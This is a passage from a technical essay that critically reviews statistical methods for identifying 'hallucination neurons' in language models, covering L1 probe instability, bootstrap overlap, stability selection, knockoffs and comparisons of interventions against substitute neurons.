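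| Neurons shared with both other datasets | overlap near zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

#### Correlated partners

For each selected neuron, the researchers found the unselected neuron most strongly correlated with it. These correlations ranged from 0.613 to 0.973, and 19 of the 22 were above 0.7. An L1 penalty tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group, so a different sample might have produced a different list.

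The check has no baseline, however. If most neurons in the model have a partner above 0.7, we would expect about 19 of 22 under any selection method. Two neurons correlated at 0.7 are also not near-copies, since they share only 49% of their variance. If a selected neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, a partner that correlates with that neuron at 0.7 could have any correlation with the label from about −0.27 to 0.97. Only the repeated removal and search that Gurnee and colleagues described would show whether the partners can substitute for the selected neurons.

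#### Bootstrap overlap

A bootstrap sample is drawn with replacement from the original dataset and is the same size, so it contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on five such samples per dataset and compared the selected sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten that share six neurons score 6/14, or 0.43.

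The averages of 0.45 to 0.69 fall below the threshold of 0.7. They are still far higher than chance, because two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share one. Some neurons are selected repeatedly, while others change between selections.

Five samples give only ten pairs to compare, and the threshold is harder to meet when the sets are small. If every fit selected four neurons, two sets that share three would score 0.6 and fail. Cavus and colleagues call their thresholds empirical guidelines and do not derive them. Researchers also interpret such scores differently. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467 when they refitted similar probes with different random seeds, and took this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a genuine signal.

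#### Agreement between penalties

In this check, the researchers refitted the probe with an L2 penalty, ranked the neurons by absolute weight, and kept the same number of top neurons as L1 had selected. Only one of ten neurons for TriviaQA, two of eight for BioASQ and none of four for NQ-Open appeared in both selections.

This is good evidence that the neurons are correlated but poor evidence that L1 chose badly. Suppose ten nearly identical neurons share a total L2 weight of 1, so that each receives 0.1, while an unrelated neuron receives 0.3. The unrelated neuron ranks first even if the only neuron the network uses is one of the ten. L1 and L2 would disagree whichever of the ten L1 had picked.

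#### Suppression against random neurons

On TriviaQA, suppressing the nine selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, which reproduced 1.4 points of the 2.4-point drop, or 58%. The remaining point equals five questions out of 500.

Cavus and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 from comparing the model with suppressed neurons to the unchanged model. They report no test of whether the selected neurons matter more than random ones, which is the question here. In MedGemma on BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points (p = 0.026), while suppressing random ones raised it by 1.8. A drop of 0.9 points is four or five questions out of 500, too few to produce that p-value in an exact test, so the researchers probably pooled their five runs. If those runs reused the same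 questions, the p-values overstate the evidence.

The direction of the effect is a bigger difficulty. If these neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should raise accuracy, but accuracy fell. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0% in Gemma and 46.7% in MedGemma. Because both interventions did harm, they look more like a general disturbance than a control for truthfulness. Perhaps some of the suppressed neurons had negative weights and were supporting true answers. The audit did not measure whether the interventions harmed the models' other abilities, which it identifies as the most important thing to test next.

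#### Overlap between datasets

The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets share four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open share none. Four shared neurons is far more than uniform random selection would produce (p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷), but this is a weak test because no sparse probe picks neurons uniformly at random. One neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, appears for TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma. Since MedGemma is a further-trained Gemma, this match is weaker evidence than one between unrelated models would be.

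The most informative result comes from a related experiment in which Cavus and colleagues applied each probe to the other datasets. The probe trained on NQ-Open separated true from false BioASQ answers with an AUC of 0.809, although it shared no neurons with the probe trained on BioASQ. Different neurons can evidently carry much the same information. This conclusion does not depend on any of the audit's thresholds.

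### Prediction, influence and location

Calling a set of neurons "hallucination neurons" makes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the set predicts false answers, it influences what the model does, and these particular neurons are where the model represents its tendency to hallucinate.

The claim that these neurons predict hallucinations holds for short factual questions. Two groups have found this using different labels, and the probes transfer between the three question datasets. The claim does not hold for every kind of error. Vaddi and Vaddi trained L1 probes on the same type of contribution score in five models and six domains, including law, moral judgement and vulnerable computer code. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Some probes did worse than guessing when tested on a new domain. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUC of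 0.210 on moral judgements.

They interpret such reversals as conflicting hallucination mechanisms, but the probes could instead be detecting which answer the model is about to give. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so this would be enough for a probe to succeed in each if the model is wrong mostly when it says "yes" in one task and "no" in the other. Some of the test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples.

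The evidence that the selected neurons influence a model depends on the behaviour. The original study found a fairly consistent effect on over-compliance, which the audit did not test, and a comparison with random neurons would make that result much stronger. The evidence for an effect on factual accuracy is poor. When Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models, the rate of false answers rose by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the activations had no significant effect either. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tried several kinds of intervention on individual neurons and whole directions, using medical questions, and found no reliable way to control hallucination in 16 combinations of model and dataset.

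The localisation claim failed when Vankadaru and colleagues compared the best *k* neurons in a layer with *k* random ones. The best neurons had a clear advantage only when *k* was below about 50, and by about 300 the two groups performed equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons reached an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe and 0.815 for a probe on the whole layer. They read the signal just before the model began its answer, a somewhat different moment from the one in the original study. But if a few hundred arbitrary neurons contain nearly all the information, a short list of good predictors is weak evidence of where the information is.

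The sparse probe can still flag false answers with little compute, and for that use it may not matter whether nine other neurons would have worked as well. But it matters to a researcher who wants to edit the neurons or explain how the model comes to hallucinate.

### Selecting by stability

A more careful selection starts by repeating the fit. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed running a selection method on many random halves of the data and keeping the candidates that it selects in a large share of the runs. They bound the expected number of false selections by

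q² / ((2π − 1)p),

where *p* is the number of candidates, *q* is the average number selected per run, and π is the share of runs in which a candidate must appear. With 348,160 neurons, 10 selections per run and a required share of 0.9, the bound is 0.0004.

The bound assumes that the method is equally likely to pick any irrelevant candidate. Correlated neurons break this assumption, so the selection is less certain than the bound suggests. An irrelevant neuron that closely follows a relevant one is much more likely to be selected than a neuron chosen at random, and selecting it is the mistake a researcher would want to avoid. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) uses pairs of non-overlapping halves and controls only the number of kept candidates that the method would rarely select. This needs weaker assumptions, but it doesn't protect against a candidate that L1 often selects for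 a bad reason.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also showed that randomly varying each candidate's penalty can select the correct set of candidates even when the conditions that ordinary L1 needs do not hold. The randomised fits by Tod and colleagues, described earlier, use a version of this idea.

Stability selection can fail badly when several candidates measure the same signal. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) illustrates this with a simulation of 200 observations and 100 candidates. Ten candidates are proxies for one strong hidden signal, each with a correlation of 0.9 to it, ten more carry weak signals of their own, and the other 80 are noise. Different proxies are selected in different subsamples, so all of them can miss the required share, like the near-copies discussed earlier. The weak candidates, which have no substitutes, can then rank above all ten proxies.

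#### Reporting groups

As before, the remedy is to count and report groups of correlated candidates instead of single ones. For the hallucination neurons, a researcher might report that at least one member of a group of twelve neurons appeared in 96% of runs, and list how often each one did. This is less quotable than naming a single neuron, but the data can support it. The researcher should form the groups from the activations alone, before looking at which members predict the label.

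Grouping controls vote splitting but assumes that the groups are right. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) warns that the stability figures can be wrong if the groups are wrong or if the relationships are more complex than pairwise correlation. For example, the blended candidate discussed earlier has a correlation of only 0.67 with each of the two relevant candidates, so a cutoff of 0.7 would leave it outside both their groups, yet the two together explain 89% of its variance. The paper instead assesses the stability of the space spanned by the selected candidates, which would detect such substitutes. The result is harder to explain to a reader who wanted a list of neurons.

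Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, combined stability selection with an elastic net, which keeps correlated neurons together and so should reduce the splitting. They searched 1.77 million neurons of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for those that predict errors in a particular part of a citation, such as the author names or the year. Suppressing the selected neurons made citations more accurate, amplifying them made citations worse, and deleting random neurons did not help. This is better evidence that the selected neurons affect the model's output than the studies of question answering provide. The narrower concept may explain the improvement as much as the selection method does, since ordinary probes for one part of a citation were close to guessing on the others, with AUCs of 0.46 to 0.59.

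#### Persistence across fits

Feldman and colleagues, who looked for latents related to the civility of public comments, used a simpler measure. They ranked the latents in each of several L1 fits and took each latent's median position, because the weights from a single fit depend on how many candidates are in the shortlist. A latent with positions 4, 3, 5, 4 and 6 has a median of 4, while one with positions 1, 2, 30, 55 and 80 has a median of 30, even though it ranked first in one fit and second in another.

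Requiring a latent to persist across fits guards against choosing one convenient shortlist, but it doesn't provide an error rate. It also assumes that a relevant latent will rank highly in most fits, which near-copies of that latent may prevent. If all the fits use the same examples, a latent that matches the labels by chance can persist through every fit. Repeating the ranking on different halves of the data would catch this.

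### Counting false selections with knockoffs

Stability measures whether a selection would recur. Knockoffs address the risk that a search through thousands of candidates will turn up some that match the label by chance. For each candidate, the researcher generates an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff, without using the labels. Swapping any candidate with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all candidates and knockoffs unchanged, so each knockoff must have the same correlations with the other candidates as the original does.

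Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to SAE latents. An L1 probe receives both the originals and the knockoffs, and each candidate gets the statistic

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its knockoff|.

For an irrelevant candidate, W is as likely to be negative as positive, because the probe has no reason to prefer the original to the imitation. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are flukes. The researcher keeps every candidate with W of at least *t*, where *t* is the smallest threshold for which

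(1 + number of candidates with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

This keeps the expected share of false selections, called the false discovery rate, at or below *q*. Even with no negative values, the fraction is 1 divided by the number selected, so with *q* = 0.1 a selection needs at least ten candidates to pass. A set of four to nine neurons, like those in the audit, could never pass.

Enkhbayar tested 512 latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M with 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. With *q* = 0.1, the method selected 129 latents. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but this is too strong, because a useful latent may go unselected when another latent already provides its information.

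The guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which almost never produces exact zeros, but SAE latents are exactly zero on many inputs. A probe could in principle use this difference to distinguish knockoffs from latents, so the true false discovery rate may differ from 10%. Estimating the correlations required more examples than candidates, so the experiment first kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of 32,768. This step may have excluded a rare latent that identifies sentiment precisely.

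Near-copies are a problem here too. If two standardised candidates have a correlation of 0.99, Enkhbayar's construction gives each one a knockoff that has a correlation of about 0.98 with it. The probe can hardly distinguish the original from the knockoff, so W stays close to zero and the method tends to miss both candidates. The construction uses one setting for the whole pool, so one such pair can weaken the test for every other candidate. Merging near-copies into groups beforehand helps.

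In this guarantee, "false" refers only to candidates that add no information about the label once the others are known. A latent that detects a full stop at the end of every positive example does add information about those labels, so it can pass, as it can pass a test with shuffled labels.

### Intervening on substitutes

Neither stability nor knockoffs can show that the network uses a candidate. For a localisation claim, the useful comparison is between the selected neurons and others that could plausibly replace them. Cavus and colleagues propose drawing control neurons from those highly correlated with the selected ones, but did not run this test.

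A researcher could pair each selected neuron with an unselected neuron from the same layer that correlates with it and has a similar contribution score. Matching the scores matters because suppressing a neuron that contributes almost nothing will have almost no effect, whatever it represents. The researcher would then suppress the selected neurons, the substitutes, and both sets together, on questions not used in the selection.

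| Selected set alone | Substitutes alone | Both together | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| effect | no effect | about the same effect | the selected neurons matter and these substitutes do not |
| effect | effect | larger effect | the two sets share the work |
| no effect | no effect | effect | each set compensates for the other |
| no effect | no effect | no effect | both sets may only read out the information, or further copies remain |

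Only the pattern in the top row supports localisation, and only relative to the substitutes tested. Random sets are still needed to measure general disturbance. One random set is too few, as the 1.8-point rise in MedGemma suggests. With 99 random sets of matched size, the researcher can rank the selected set's effect among theirs, and it would exceed all 99 by chance 1% of the time.

Even a clear win over random sets can mislead if the researcher measures only one outcome. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports an experiment in which deleting 200 SAE latents changed a model's behaviour by four to eight standard deviations more than deleting random latents did. A check of the answers showed that the deletion made the model invent more. On questions about entities the model knew, incorrect answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to none. Before this check, the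 effect had looked like evidence of a mechanism that controls when the model declines to answer. Researchers who intervene on hallucination neurons should therefore count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately, and include some unrelated tasks to see whether the model still works.
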